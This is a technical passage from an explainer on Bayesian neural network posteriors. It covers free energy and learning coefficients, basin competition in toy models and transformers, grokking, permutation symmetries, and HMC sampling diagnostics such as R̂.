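where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Taking minus the logarithm,

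F ≈ nLₙ(w∗) + λ log n − log(c Γ(λ + 1)).

The last term doesn't depend on n, and most accounts drop it. The other terms are a penalty for poor fit, which grows in proportion to n, and a penalty for complexity, which grows only as log n. The complexity penalty arises because weights with an excess loss well above 1/n contribute almost nothing, and the volume of weights with a loss within 1/n of the minimum shrinks as n^(−λ). In a regular model, λ = d/2, which reproduces the factor n^(−d/2) in the Laplace approximation.

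This derivation assumes that the training loss rises above its minimum exactly as the population loss does. Watanabe's theorem allows for the random difference between them, which adds a term that stays bounded as n grows. A multiplicity m above 1 subtracts (m − 1) log log n, and log log n is only 2.4 at n = 50,000.

The basin weights follow from the free energies:

πₖ = exp(−Fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Fⱼ).

For two basins A and B whose best weights have losses L_A and L_B, this becomes

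log(π_A / π_B) ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n + constant.

Because n grows faster than log n, the posterior always favours the basin with the lower loss once n is large enough. If the losses are equal, it favours the basin with the lower λ.

### Local and global coefficients

The whole posterior also has a learning coefficient, which describes how its total mass shrinks as n grows. Suppose several basins share the lowest possible loss L₀. Their masses add up to

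exp(−nL₀) (C₁ n^(−λ₁) + C₂ n^(−λ₂) + …),

and for large n the term with the smallest λ outweighs the rest. The global coefficient is therefore the smallest local coefficient among the best solutions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, use the same approximation when the losses differ. They replace the free energy of the whole posterior with that of whichever basin has the lowest free energy at the given n.

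A local coefficient measured at one of the best solutions is therefore an upper bound on the global one. If such a network has λ = 40, the global coefficient is at most 40, and it could be lower if an undiscovered basin with the same loss has a smaller λ. The bound doesn't apply to a network whose loss is above the minimum, because its λ can be far below the global value. People rarely know whether a large network has reached the lowest possible population loss, so they can seldom be confident that the bound applies.

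### How more data can reverse the balance

Take two basins, where the best weights in A have an average loss 0.010 higher than the best weights in B. Let λ be 10 in A and 30 in B. With natural logarithms and no constant term,

log(π_A / π_B) = −0.010n + 20 log n.

| Examples n | A's penalty for higher loss | A's advantage from lower λ | log(π_A / π_B) | A's share of the mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
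| 5,000 | 50 | 170.3 | 120.3 | almost 100% |
| 19,000 | 190 | 197.0 | 7.0 | 99.9% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 198.1 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 216.4 | −283.6 | almost 0% |

The two basins have equal posterior mass near n = 19,800. Around that point, each additional example lowers the log ratio by about 0.009, so A's share drops from 99% to 1% over roughly 1,000 examples. The constant term can shift the crossover but is unlikely to prevent it. A constant term that favoured A by a factor of 22,000 would delay the crossover by about 1,100 examples.

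Sampling only in A would give λ = 10 at every sample size, and sampling only in B would give 30. Neither value changes when nearly all the posterior mass moves from A to B, so a researcher who sampled in only one basin would not notice the reversal. Predicting it requires the losses and coefficients of both basins.

Changing the temperature can also change which basin the posterior favours. In a tempered posterior, nβ replaces n in both terms. With 50,000 examples and β = 1/log n, the usual choice for estimating λ, nβ is about 4,600. Nearly all the tempered posterior's mass is then in A, although nearly all the ordinary posterior's mass is in B. So even if an LLC sampler could move freely between basins, the share of time it spent in each would not match that basin's share of the posterior mass at β = 1.

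In these formulas, n is the number of training examples, not the number of training steps. When a network trains on a fixed data set, the posterior and the loss surface stay the same throughout, so a sudden change in the network's solution during training is not a change in the posterior. It may still resemble the way the posterior changes as n grows, and several experiments have looked for a connection.

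### Polygons in a toy model

Chen and colleagues tested the free energy formula on a network small enough that they could classify many of its solutions. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them into two, and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W has two rows and six columns and b holds six biases, so there are 18 parameters. Each column of W represents one of the inputs and can be drawn as an arrow in the plane.

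The gradient of the loss is zero when the arrows point to the corners of certain regular polygons. In a hexagon, all six inputs have an arrow. In a pentagon, five inputs have one and the network ignores the sixth. In a variant of the pentagon, the bias for the ignored input is 1/12, the input's average value, so the network always outputs that average for it.

For these three solutions, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating a hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, but the loss rises in the other 17 directions, so λ = 8.5. In a pentagon, the ignored input's bias and the two coordinates of its arrow can also change within limits without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7. In the variant, changing those three numbers raises the loss, so λ is again 8.5.

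Chen and colleagues used a Gaussian prior and assumed that it accounted for most of the differences between the constant terms. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases, so its prior density is lower. The table gives the constant terms and the resulting free energies.

| Solution | Loss | λ | Prior term | F at n = 400 | F at n = 1,000 | F at n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.62 | 73.1 | 120.7 | 194.3 |
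| Pentagon that guesses the average | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 3.63 | 79.3 | 124.1 | 191.8 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.38 | 76.6 | 113.3 | 167.4 |

The formula predicts that the hexagon overtakes the pentagon at n = 601. Without the prior term, it would predict about 445, so the constants matter a good deal when data sets are this small.

To check the prediction, Chen and colleagues generated 10 data sets at each sample size and sampled the posterior with a self-tuning version of HMC. They started six chains at random for each data set and kept 3,000 samples in total. They then sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the arrows and the number of positive biases. The switch from pentagons to hexagons came between n = 600 and n = 700, close to the prediction. Below about 400 examples, the sorting became unreliable.

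HMC seldom crosses high ridges, so the proportions could partly reflect where the chains began. But the prediction uses only the losses, the coefficients and the prior, so an artefact of the starting points would be unlikely to produce a switch at the predicted sample size.

### Gradient descent in the same model

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on 1,000 examples. They started one set of 30 runs near a square, a solution with high loss, so that the network might pass through several others. The network moved from one classified solution to another in fewer than a third of these runs. Another 400 runs started from posterior samples drawn at n = 100.

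The loss tended to stay on plateaus that matched the classified solutions and then drop suddenly, and the estimated λ rose with each drop. In one sequence, the network went from a kind of square to the pentagon and then to the variant that predicts the average. Chen and colleagues never saw a network go from the pentagon to the hexagon.

They propose that every such transition in training has a "Bayesian antecedent", meaning that the posterior switches between the same two solutions at some sample size. A switch in the posterior may not occur in training, since a high ridge or a long distance between the solutions could stop SGD from making it. Their analysis supports an antecedent for every transition they observed except two between highly degenerate squares, where it was inconclusive.

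The hypothesis places few restrictions on training. Leaving constants aside, any step that lowers the loss and raises λ has an antecedent at some sample size, which need not be the one used for training. In the table, at n = 1,000, the hexagon has about 1,700 times the posterior mass of the pentagon, and the pentagon has about 30 times that of its variant. The step from the pentagon to the variant therefore took the network to the solution with the least posterior mass of the three. The variant has more posterior mass than the pentagon only from near n = 1,600.

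There is better evidence that the posterior and training take their steps in a similar order. If the posterior passes through a series of solutions as n grows, each step must lower the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. The step from the square to the pentagon lowers it by about 0.018 per unit of λ, and the step to the variant by about 0.005. These steps are predicted at about n = 380 and n = 1,600, in the same order as during training. But the posterior would switch to the hexagon between them, at n = 601, and training does not pass through the hexagon.

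### A general solution that fades

In larger networks, researchers can't list all the solutions, but they can sometimes compare two that they understand. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights. The task was again to infer a noisy linear rule from examples, but here every rule came from a fixed list of M rules, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768. They also trained a network on an unlimited supply of rules.

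There are two good ways to do the task. A network can memorise the list and average its rules, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far. This is the best possible method when M is finite, but it fails on rules that aren't on the list. Alternatively, it can ignore the list and use ridge regression, which fits a line by least squares while shrinking its coefficients towards zero. Ridge regression works for new rules too, and it is nearly optimal on the training rules when M is large.

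Carroll and colleagues found that for M between 16 and 128, the networks first approached ridge regression and later moved to the memorising solution. The networks' error on new rules fell and then rose again. The change also showed in their predictions on sequences from a familiar rule, one that was on every list.

Earlier explanations accounted for only half of this. A preference for simplicity could explain why ridge regression appears, and a preference for accuracy could explain why it disappears. The free energy formula accounts for both, because it gives accuracy more weight as n grows. The table shows the prediction when training time replaces sample size.

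| Number of rules | Memorising solution compared with ridge regression | Predicted course of training | Observed course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Much lower loss and lower λ | Straight to memorising | Straight to memorising for the smallest M |
| Intermediate | Lower loss but higher λ | Ridge regression first, then memorising | Ridge regression first, then memorising for M from 16 to 128 |
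| Large | Slightly lower loss but much higher λ | Ridge regression until very late | Ridge regression to the end for M of 362 or more |

Networks trained with M of 182 or 256 ended up somewhere between the two solutions.

To check the assumptions in the table, Carroll and colleagues computed the losses of both ideal methods. The gap between the losses shrank as M grew, as expected. Estimating λ required actual networks, so they used small-M networks from the end of training to represent memorising and large-M ones to represent ridge regression. The estimated λ of the memorising networks rose with M and crossed the value for ridge regression around the M at which the transient behaviour began.

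This is good but indirect evidence for the explanation. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that networks at the end of training may differ from the solutions that influenced them midway. The estimated λ of the memorising networks also stopped rising above M = 32, which the explanation had not predicted. One possible reason is that these networks had not fully memorised the rules.

For any finite M, memorising has a lower loss than ridge regression, so the posterior must eventually favour it, but the networks with M above the threshold never left ridge regression. They may not have trained for long enough. If the loss gap were 0.0001 and the gap in λ were 100, the posterior wouldn't switch to memorising until about 17 million examples. Carroll and colleagues list other possible explanations, including limited capacity, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between training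 and Bayesian selection. Their preliminary analysis didn't settle which was correct.

### Grokking

Training can also lower λ. In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. The training loss is already near zero before the improvement, so a further fall in the loss can't explain it. Cullen and colleagues propose that the network moves from a memorising basin to a generalising basin with a lower λ.

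They studied addition modulo a prime number p, in which the sum starts again from zero when it reaches p. The network has d = 2p inputs, which encode the two numbers, and p outputs. The formula given earlier for networks with K squaring units, λ = K(d + p − 1)/2, holds under these conditions:

- The network computes the true function.
- Every hidden unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights.
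- The units have no special algebraic relations that would make some of their directions redundant.
- K(d + p − 1) is smaller than pd(d + 1)/2, the number of dimensions in the space of functions that such networks can represent.
- The loss can detect every small change within that space.

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 1,024 × 158/2 = 80,896. The size condition holds up to about 1,900 hidden units.

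However, the last condition can't hold for this network. The complete addition table has 53² = 2,809 sums, and the network gives 53 outputs for each, or 148,877 numbers. At most that many independent directions can change the outputs, so counting directions in the same way gives a λ of at most about 74,400. The formula gives a higher value because it also counts changes to the function that would show up only on inputs that never occur in this task.

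For the memorising basin, Cullen and colleagues assume that the hidden layer stays at its random starting values and only the output weights learn. This puts λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or about 2,800 and 27,100 here. The formulas therefore give the memorising solution a lower coefficient than the generalising one, contrary to the proposal.

The comparison isn't fair, because the memorising calculation leaves out every direction in the hidden weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that a generalising network might effectively use fewer units, which would lower its λ. Its λ would fall below 27,100 only if it used at most 343 of its 1,024 units. So far, the evidence that λ falls comes from measurements.

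Cullen and colleagues trained networks of this size from 100 random seeds, using 40% of the addition table, or about 1,120 sums. Training accuracy rose almost at once. The LLC estimate, which uses only the training data, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the remaining sums rose sharply. The trace of the Hessian, a standard measure of sharpness, followed a similar path until the network generalised, but then began to rise while the LLC estimate kept falling and eventually levelled off. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was still simplifying the network while making the remaining directions steeper.

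They also varied p and K, and the final LLC estimate grew roughly in proportion to each. This matches the form of their formula but doesn't test the predicted size. In a separate check on a single trained network, changing the sampler's settings changed the estimate by orders of magnitude, so Cullen and colleagues compare only estimates made with the same settings. They used nβ = 30, at which the density on a ridge 0.01 above the basin floor is only 26% lower than at the floor, so the samples may well have spread beyond a single basin.

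They distinguish sample size from training time. The data set stays fixed during training, so the basin weights do too. If the two basins have the same training loss and the generalising one has a λ lower by 5, the formula gives it about 10¹⁵ times the mass at this sample size, ignoring constant factors. The posterior could therefore favour the generalising basin before training starts, and the delay would only reflect how long SGD takes to reach it.

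A Bayesian antecedent for grokking is harder to find. When the two basins have equal loss, the main terms of the formula favour the one with the lower λ at every sample size, so the posterior would never switch. Carroll and colleagues note that their tradeoff between loss and λ doesn't cover transitions that reduce complexity, although lower-order terms could produce them. For instance, if the constants favoured the memorising basin by a factor of e³⁰ and the generalising basin's λ were lower by 5, the posterior would switch to the generalising basin at n = e⁶, or about 400.

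The theory also fits memorising basins less well than it fits the polygons. Watanabe's theorem requires weights that minimise the population loss, but a memorising network's weights minimise only the training loss, because the network gives wrong answers for most sums outside its training set. A larger training set would include some of those sums, and the basin might then no longer have a low loss.

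### Whether SGD samples the posterior

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that a posterior sampler lands in each basin with probability proportional to the basin's posterior mass. SGD would do the same, at a temperature set by the size of its noise, if that noise were equally strong everywhere and in all directions.

Real networks don't meet this condition. The noise in SGD comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples. At weights that fit every example perfectly, a squared-error loss has zero gradient on each one, so the noise disappears and the weights stop changing. A posterior sampler would keep moving and could eventually reach a basin with more mass.

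*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) covers what happens after SGD has reached a basin. With a constant learning rate, SGD moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. If the settings are chosen well, the distribution of the parameters it visits can approximate the posterior near that optimum. The analysis doesn't cover which basin SGD reaches.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) makes the most direct comparison. For several standard architectures and data sets, it estimates how often training to zero error produces each function, and compares this with the function's posterior probability given zero training error. The two probabilities were closely correlated, and SGD mostly found the small fraction of functions with high posterior probability. The paper concludes that the preference for simple functions doesn't come mainly from SGD itself, and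 that SGD behaves to first order like a Bayesian sampler, though the two may differ in smaller ways.

The 2020 result is about functions, so it doesn't show that training reaches basins in proportion to their mass. A function's probability is the total mass of the basins that compute it, including symmetric copies, so SGD could find functions in the right proportions while strongly favouring some basins over others. SGD could also find a particular function much more or less often than sampling from the posterior would, because the correlation can still be close when the functions' probabilities vary so widely.

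Requiring zero training error also removes differences in fit, whereas the polygons differ in loss. At n = 1,000, the hexagon has most of the posterior mass because it fits better, but SGD stops at a pentagon. The two findings are compatible. Volume may largely determine which function SGD finds among those that fit perfectly, while ridges and distance can keep it from reaching a better fit.

### Measuring volume directly

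The volume hypothesis is that training tends to find solutions with a large volume. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* notes that this hypothesis makes similar predictions to the idea that training samples the posterior, since networks usually start from a Gaussian or uniform distribution. If that distribution is also the prior, a region's volume, weighted by the distribution, is the probability that a random start lands in it.

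Of the paper's two versions of this "local volume", the one based on predictions is stricter than the one based on loss, but its connection to the training loss is looser. The paper applies the stricter version to a Pythia language model with 31 million weights, allowing predictions to differ from the trained network's by a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.)

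The loss version has an advantage over λ for comparing basins because, at a tolerance of 1/n, it measures roughly cn^(−λ), including the constant c that an LLC estimate leaves out. Such constants matter when the main terms are nearly balanced. In the polygon model, the prior term alone moved the predicted swap from 445 examples to 601.

A basin's local volume alone doesn't determine its share of the posterior. The probability of finding a trained network by drawing weights at random can be extremely small even if its basin holds most of the posterior, because the other regions that fit the data could be even smaller.

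## Whether different basins hold different solutions

Many basins of the posterior are certainly copies of one another, because relabelling a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function. If every basin were a copy of one solution, analysing a single basin would lose very little. The weight the posterior gives each basin wouldn't affect predictions, and the geometry around one trained network would describe all the others. How much the basins differ after the copies are removed is an open question.

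### Counting the copies

As in the seven-parameter network of Egéa and colleagues, reordering the K hidden units of a tanh layer doesn't change the function the network computes, and neither does flipping the sign of every weight into and out of one unit, including its bias. There are K! orders and, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), two choices of sign for each unit, so the layer has K!·2^K equivalent settings of its weights.

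For K = 10, that is 3,628,800 × 1,024, or about 3.7 billion. Two layers of 64 units give about 5 × 10²¹⁶. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) also puts the number above 10²⁰⁰ for networks considered small.

If the prior treats all units alike and is symmetric around zero, every copy of a basin has the same mass Z. With C copies, the total mass is CZ, and the free energy of all of them together is

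−log(CZ) = F − log C.

For ten tanh units, log C is about 22. It doesn't depend on the number of examples n, so it leaves the λ log n term unchanged. At n = 50,000, log n is 10.8, so log C has about the same effect as a difference of 2 in λ. It affects only comparisons between solutions with different numbers of copies, because otherwise it cancels.

ReLU units don't allow sign flips, but scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor gives a continuous family of equivalent settings. The usual Gaussian prior favours the settings with smaller weights. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) proved in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that exactly one rescaling minimises the sum of the squared weights. Yet the small networks they trained with weight decay, which penalises that sum, never reached this minimum. A trained ReLU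 network may therefore not be at the most probable point even among settings that compute the same function.

### Solutions with spare units

Some solutions have fewer distinct copies because some relabellings give back the same weights. If two units are identical, swapping them changes nothing, which halves the count. If a unit's weights are all zero, flipping their signs changes nothing either. With four all-zero units out of ten, 4!·2⁴ = 384 relabellings have no effect, so the number of distinct copies falls from 3.7 billion to about 9.7 million.

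This lowers the solution's log mass by log 384, or about 6, but a lower λ can more than make up for it. In a network with one input, one output and no biases, a working unit has two weights that the data determine, and it adds 1 to λ. A unit with an outgoing weight of zero adds at most 1/2, because its incoming weight can take any value. Four spare units in place of working ones therefore lower λ by at least 2. If two solutions fit equally well, a λ lower by 2 adds about 22 to log mass at n = 50,000, and more as n grows.

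A spare unit also connects the copies to each other. Suppose that unit 1 does job A, unit 2 does job B, and unit 3 has an outgoing weight of zero. Units 1 and 2 can trade jobs as follows:

1. Change unit 3's incoming weights to match unit 1's, then gradually shift the outgoing weight from unit 1 to unit 3. Unit 3 now does job A, and unit 1 is spare.
2. Move job B from unit 2 to unit 1 in the same way.
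3. Move job A from unit 3 to unit 2.

One spare unit is enough to connect every order of the units and, with tanh, every choice of signs by paths along which the network's output, and therefore the loss, stays constant. The billions of basins that look separate are then a single connected region.

### Aligning two networks

Two networks trained from different random starts will usually have their units in different orders, even if they have learned the same features. Comparing them weight by weight is then misleading. Permutation alignment looks for the order in which they match best:

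1. For a given layer, measure how similar each unit of network A is to each unit of network B, either from their weights or from their activity on a set of inputs.
2. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.
3. Reorder B's units accordingly, along with the weights that connect them to the next layer.
4. Repeat for the other layers. If the similarities depend on the weights, reordering one layer changes them in its neighbours, so this can take several rounds.

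One can then apply the straight-line test for a shared basin to the aligned networks. The barrier is the greatest amount by which the loss along the line exceeds a straight-line interpolation of the two end losses:

max over t from 0 to 1 of L((1 − t)w_A + t w_B) − (1 − t)L(w_A) − t L(w_B).

For example, let network A compute tanh(x) − tanh(3x) with two units, whose incoming weights are 1 and 3 and whose outgoing weights are 1 and −1. Let B be the same network with the units in the opposite order. Halfway between A and B, both incoming weights are 2 and both outgoing weights are 0, so the network outputs zero for every input. Aligning B's units with A's makes the two weight settings identical, which removes the barrier.

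In real networks, alignment can lower the barrier without making the weights identical. A stronger hypothesis is that alignment removes the barrier altogether, so that independently trained networks lie in one basin once their units are in matching order. Laurent and colleagues lean toward this view, attributing low-loss connections between networks mainly to permutation and scaling symmetries and citing work by Entezari and colleagues. Sommer and colleagues cite a suggestion by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa that the connections also depend on the kind of solution that gradient-based training tends to find. If so, barriers might be low between trained networks but not between typical draws from the posterior.

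Two networks can compute different functions even when the loss barrier between them is zero. The loss is an average over examples, so two networks can have the same loss while making mistakes on different inputs.

### Low-loss paths

A path between two solutions can also bend. Sommer and colleagues review evidence that low-loss regions generally connect the local optima of neural networks, and mention Draxler and colleagues' conjecture that all the optima might lie on a single connected surface.

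Two solutions joined by a low-loss path are by definition in the same basin. If we split the basin in two anyway, the posterior weight of each part depends on where we split it. A local sampler started there also meets no loss barrier along the path. How far it travels depends on its settings, and the LLC can vary along the way.

But a path can exist without a sampler finding it. Suppose a passage connects two wide regions and has the same low loss, but is half as wide as they are in each of 100 directions. A slice through the passage then has only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, of the volume of a slice through either region, so a sampler would almost never pass through, even though there is no barrier in the loss. Sommer and colleagues therefore treat connection as relative to the sampler, as well as to the prior and the data.

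In the smallest two-layer network, sign-flipped copies of a solution exist at every sample size, but they become separate posterior modes only when there are enough data to overcome the prior. The network computes w₂w₁x, so the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 0.01, and n measurements at x = 1 with noise of variance 1 average exactly 1, the posterior has a single peak at zero up to n = 100. At n = 110 it has two peaks, and the density at zero, between them, is lower than at the peaks by a factor of only 1.6. At n = 200, the factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰.

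### A thousand image classifiers

To look for variety beyond the copies, Laurent and colleagues trained 1,000 networks independently on each of three image tasks and used each set to estimate the posterior. They compared these estimates with distributions built around one trained network and with distributions built around ten.

They made the comparison twice, once with the original weights and once after putting every network's units into a standard order and scale. If all the basins were reordered and rescaled copies of one another, then in the second comparison the distributions around one network should do as well as those around ten. The table gives the distances from the second comparison for three approximations. A smaller distance means a closer approximation, and distances are comparable only within a task.

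| Approximation | MNIST digits, 1 network | MNIST digits, 10 networks | CIFAR-100, 1 network | CIFAR-100, 10 networks | TinyImageNet, 1 network | TinyImageNet, 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 14.3 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| SWAG | 14.6 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Laplace | 9.5 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

In eight of the nine pairs, ten networks are closer. Some of the difference probably comes from the ordering method, which sorts units by their largest weights. Two units with nearly equal largest weights can easily be sorted in the opposite order in another network, which makes separately trained networks look more varied than they are. The reference distribution also consists of training results, so it has any bias that training has toward some basins.

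Comparing the networks' predictions avoids the ordering problem, because reordering a network's units doesn't change its predictions. Laurent and colleagues compared pairs of the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18s this way, using mutual information, which for two networks equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Fort and colleagues used for ensembles. Laurent and colleagues found no sign that any pair had collapsed to the same function, and the amount of disagreement hardly varied from pair to pair. They conclude that training is extremely unlikely to produce two similar networks, and that the posterior is far more complex than its symmetries alone would make it.

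The same pairs of networks varied more in how much they disagreed on photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on. A pair's disagreement on house numbers did not correlate significantly with its disagreement on CIFAR-100, so two networks that are unusually alike on familiar images are not especially likely to be alike on unfamiliar ones.

These results show that trained ResNet-18s don't all compute the same function. The networks could still be in the same basin, since a low-loss path could connect networks that compute different functions.

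### Separate in some layers, connected in others

Sommer and colleagues ran actual posterior samplers, which limited them to small networks. They used fully connected networks with up to seven layers of up to 64 units each, on six standard regression data sets. Their main sampler was NUTS, a self-tuning version of HMC, and they ran up to 12 chains from different starts.

In a seven-layer network, the chains occupied clearly separate modes in the first layer's weights. They overlapped and moved more in deeper layers, then concentrated again in the output layer. Sommer and colleagues conjecture that the inputs and outputs constrain the layers next to them, while units in the middle are much freer to change and exchange roles. If so, the number of separate modes that matter would grow much more slowly than the number of copies, which would make sampling more practical.

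The prediction results are consistent with this. Adding chains improved the log score and corrected the overconfidence of a single chain, which could not happen if every chain had sampled an exact copy of the same basin. But 12 chains were enough for good results, and an earlier study that ran more than 1,200 chains also found that the gains levelled off early. The networks seem to have several distinct kinds of solution and an enormous number of copies of each.

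Some differences between chains come from failures of the sampler. With ReLU units, many chains got stuck near their random starting points and predicted worse than a linear model. Sommer and colleagues left such chains out of their first comparison. They later avoided the problem by starting each chain at a trained network, as in a deep ensemble.

This also let them measure what sampling adds to an ensemble. With 1,000 samples, the log score was better than the plain ensemble's on all six data sets, rising from 0.19 to 0.58 on the airfoil data, for instance. Jordahn and colleagues had found that local structure made large ensembles worse, but they used much larger networks and Gaussian or other approximate descriptions of each basin. In the small networks sampled here, both the region around each solution and the set of separate solutions contain variety that is useful for prediction.

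### HMC on a realistic network

The most ambitious attempt to sample a realistic network's posterior is the HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues. Their main image classifier was a 20-layer residual network trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. For IMDB film reviews, they combined convolutional layers with an LSTM, a type of network that reads text in order.

On CIFAR-10, they ran three chains from separate random starts, discarded the first 50 rounds of each and kept the next 240 samples. Each sample took about an hour on 512 TPU processors, so a chain took about 12 days. In total, the sampler passed through the training data more than 60 million times, compared with 500 times for a single trained network and 25,000 for an ensemble of 50. On the film reviews, they kept 400 samples from each of three chains.

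The table compares accuracy on ordinary test images and on images with 16 kinds of corruption. It also gives the share of images on which each method chose the same label as HMC. For HMC, this is how often one chain chose the same label as the other two combined.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC, ordinary images | Agreement with HMC, corrupted images |
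|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |

HMC was the most accurate on ordinary images and also beat the trained network and the ensemble on the film reviews. The image comparison did not use data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), which normally helps SGD.

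On corrupted images, HMC did no better than a single trained network and about 6 percentage points worse than the ensemble. At high levels of corruption, HMC did worse than the single network. But it was slightly better than the ensemble at recognising images from other data sets as unfamiliar.

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the weakness to the quality of individual samples. A typical draw from the posterior fits the training data less well than a network trained with SGD. Averaging hundreds of draws makes up for this on ordinary images, but not on corrupted ones. They tested this explanation on a smaller network by adding noise to MNIST test images. At one noise level, the SGD network classified nearly 60% of the images correctly, while a single HMC sample classified only about 20% correctly. When they lowered the temperature to 0.001, which concentrates the posterior on its best-fitting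 weights, HMC did about as well as SGD.

The trained network at the centre of a local analysis is therefore not a typical draw from the posterior, even if its basin contains most of the probability mass.

### What R̂ measures

The variance ratio with which Izmailov and colleagues compared their chains is called R̂. Choose any number that can be computed from the weights, such as a predicted probability. Let W be its average variance within a chain, and let V be the variance of the chains' means. For M long chains,

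R̂ ≈ 1 + ((M + 1)/M) × V/W.

With three chains, R̂ stays below 1.1 as long as V is less than 7.5% of W.

Most of the predicted probabilities passed this threshold, but it is fairly lenient when the samples within a chain vary a lot, as HMC's do. On some test images, the probability of the correct label swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one sample to the next. If a probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 within a chain, the chains' means can have a standard deviation of 0.08 and still pass, which is enough to change the predicted label in a close case. Each CIFAR-10 image has ten probabilities, so the 9% that failed amount to nearly one per image on average, although they may be concentrated on the difficult images.

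Copies alone could produce the very large values of R̂ found for some weights. Suppose two hidden units have incoming weights near +1 and −1 in one chain, and another chain has the same units in the opposite order. Each weight then has a mean of +1 in one chain and −1 in the other. If its standard deviation within each chain is 0.1, R̂ is about 300, although the two chains make identical predictions.

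The small R̂ values of the other weights are also hard to interpret, because most weights had nearly the same spread as under the prior. A weight that covers its whole prior range in every chain will have an R̂ near 1, even if the chains differ in other ways. Sommer and colleagues similarly warn that large variance within chains in deeper layers can make a network look converged when its first layer isn't. They recommend checking each layer separately and comparing successive parts of one chain instead of different chains.

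Another option is to compute R̂ for quantities that don't change when the units are relabelled, such as the training loss or the total squared weight of a layer. A high value would then mean that the chains differ in some way other than the order of their units.

### Whether the chains agree on unfamiliar images

In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the samples that Izmailov and colleagues had released. All three chains predicted the same label for 90% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but for less than 60% of the images with some kinds of corruption.

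To find out how much of this came from the limited number of samples, they created artificial chains by randomly resampling the first chain. These agreed on more than 94% of the images for every kind of corruption. The real chains also differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some corruptions, and the second chain was less accurate than the others on all of them. Sharma and colleagues conclude that no chain had explored the full range of the posterior's predictions, and that more chains would probably find new predictions.

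The resampling test somewhat exaggerates the contrast because it treats the 240 HMC samples as independent. Successive samples resemble each other, so together they contain less information than 240 independent draws. But a difference in the same direction across all the corruptions is hard to attribute to chance.

The chains therefore agree fairly well on images like the training data and much less on others. This is compatible with the R̂ results, which Izmailov and colleagues computed on ordinary test data. The disagreement on other images doesn't show that the chains are in different basins, since they could be in different parts of one large region.

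### Whether the chains overweight small basins

A more serious objection, suggested by the large R̂ values for some weights, is that the chains may jump rapidly between basins and spend too much time in small ones, where solutions tend to generalise badly. The apparent finding that Bayesian averaging generalises worse than SGD would then be an artefact of the sampler.

The accuracy figures don't support the premise. On ordinary test images, HMC was about 6 percentage points more accurate than a network trained with SGD and 1 point more accurate than the ensemble. It was less accurate only on corrupted images, and Bayes' rule gives no guarantee for data that differ from what the model assumes.

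Corruption can also hurt HMC for a reason unrelated to the sizes of basins. Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. The training data then don't constrain the weights attached to it, so their posterior is the same as their prior. SGD with weight decay would instead shrink them towards zero. If noise in a test image makes that pixel nonzero, each HMC sample adds a random amount to the calculation. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 narrows the distribution of such weights by a factor of about 32, which would help explain why it closed the gap on noisy MNIST images. Izmailov and colleagues didn't test this mechanism in these experiments.

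The proposed cause is also at odds with the way HMC works. Its accept-reject step ensures that, once a chain has reached the posterior distribution, moves between any two basins A and B balance:

π_A × P(A to B) = π_B × P(B to A).

Suppose that basin A has 99% of the posterior mass and basin B has 1%. If a chain in A has a 0.1% chance of moving to B in each round, a chain in B has a 9.9% chance of moving to A. Because the chain is 99 times as likely to leave B as to leave A, it spends 1% of its time in B in the long run. Frequent jumps between the basins bring it closer to the correct proportions.

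Chains that jump between regions too rarely can weight those regions wrongly. A chain that never leaves its region draws all its samples there, however small the region's mass, so the share of samples from each region depends on where the chains began. In Izmailov and colleagues' algorithm, the 50 discarded rounds have no accept-reject step, so nothing in that phase guarantees that the chains reach regions in proportion to their mass.

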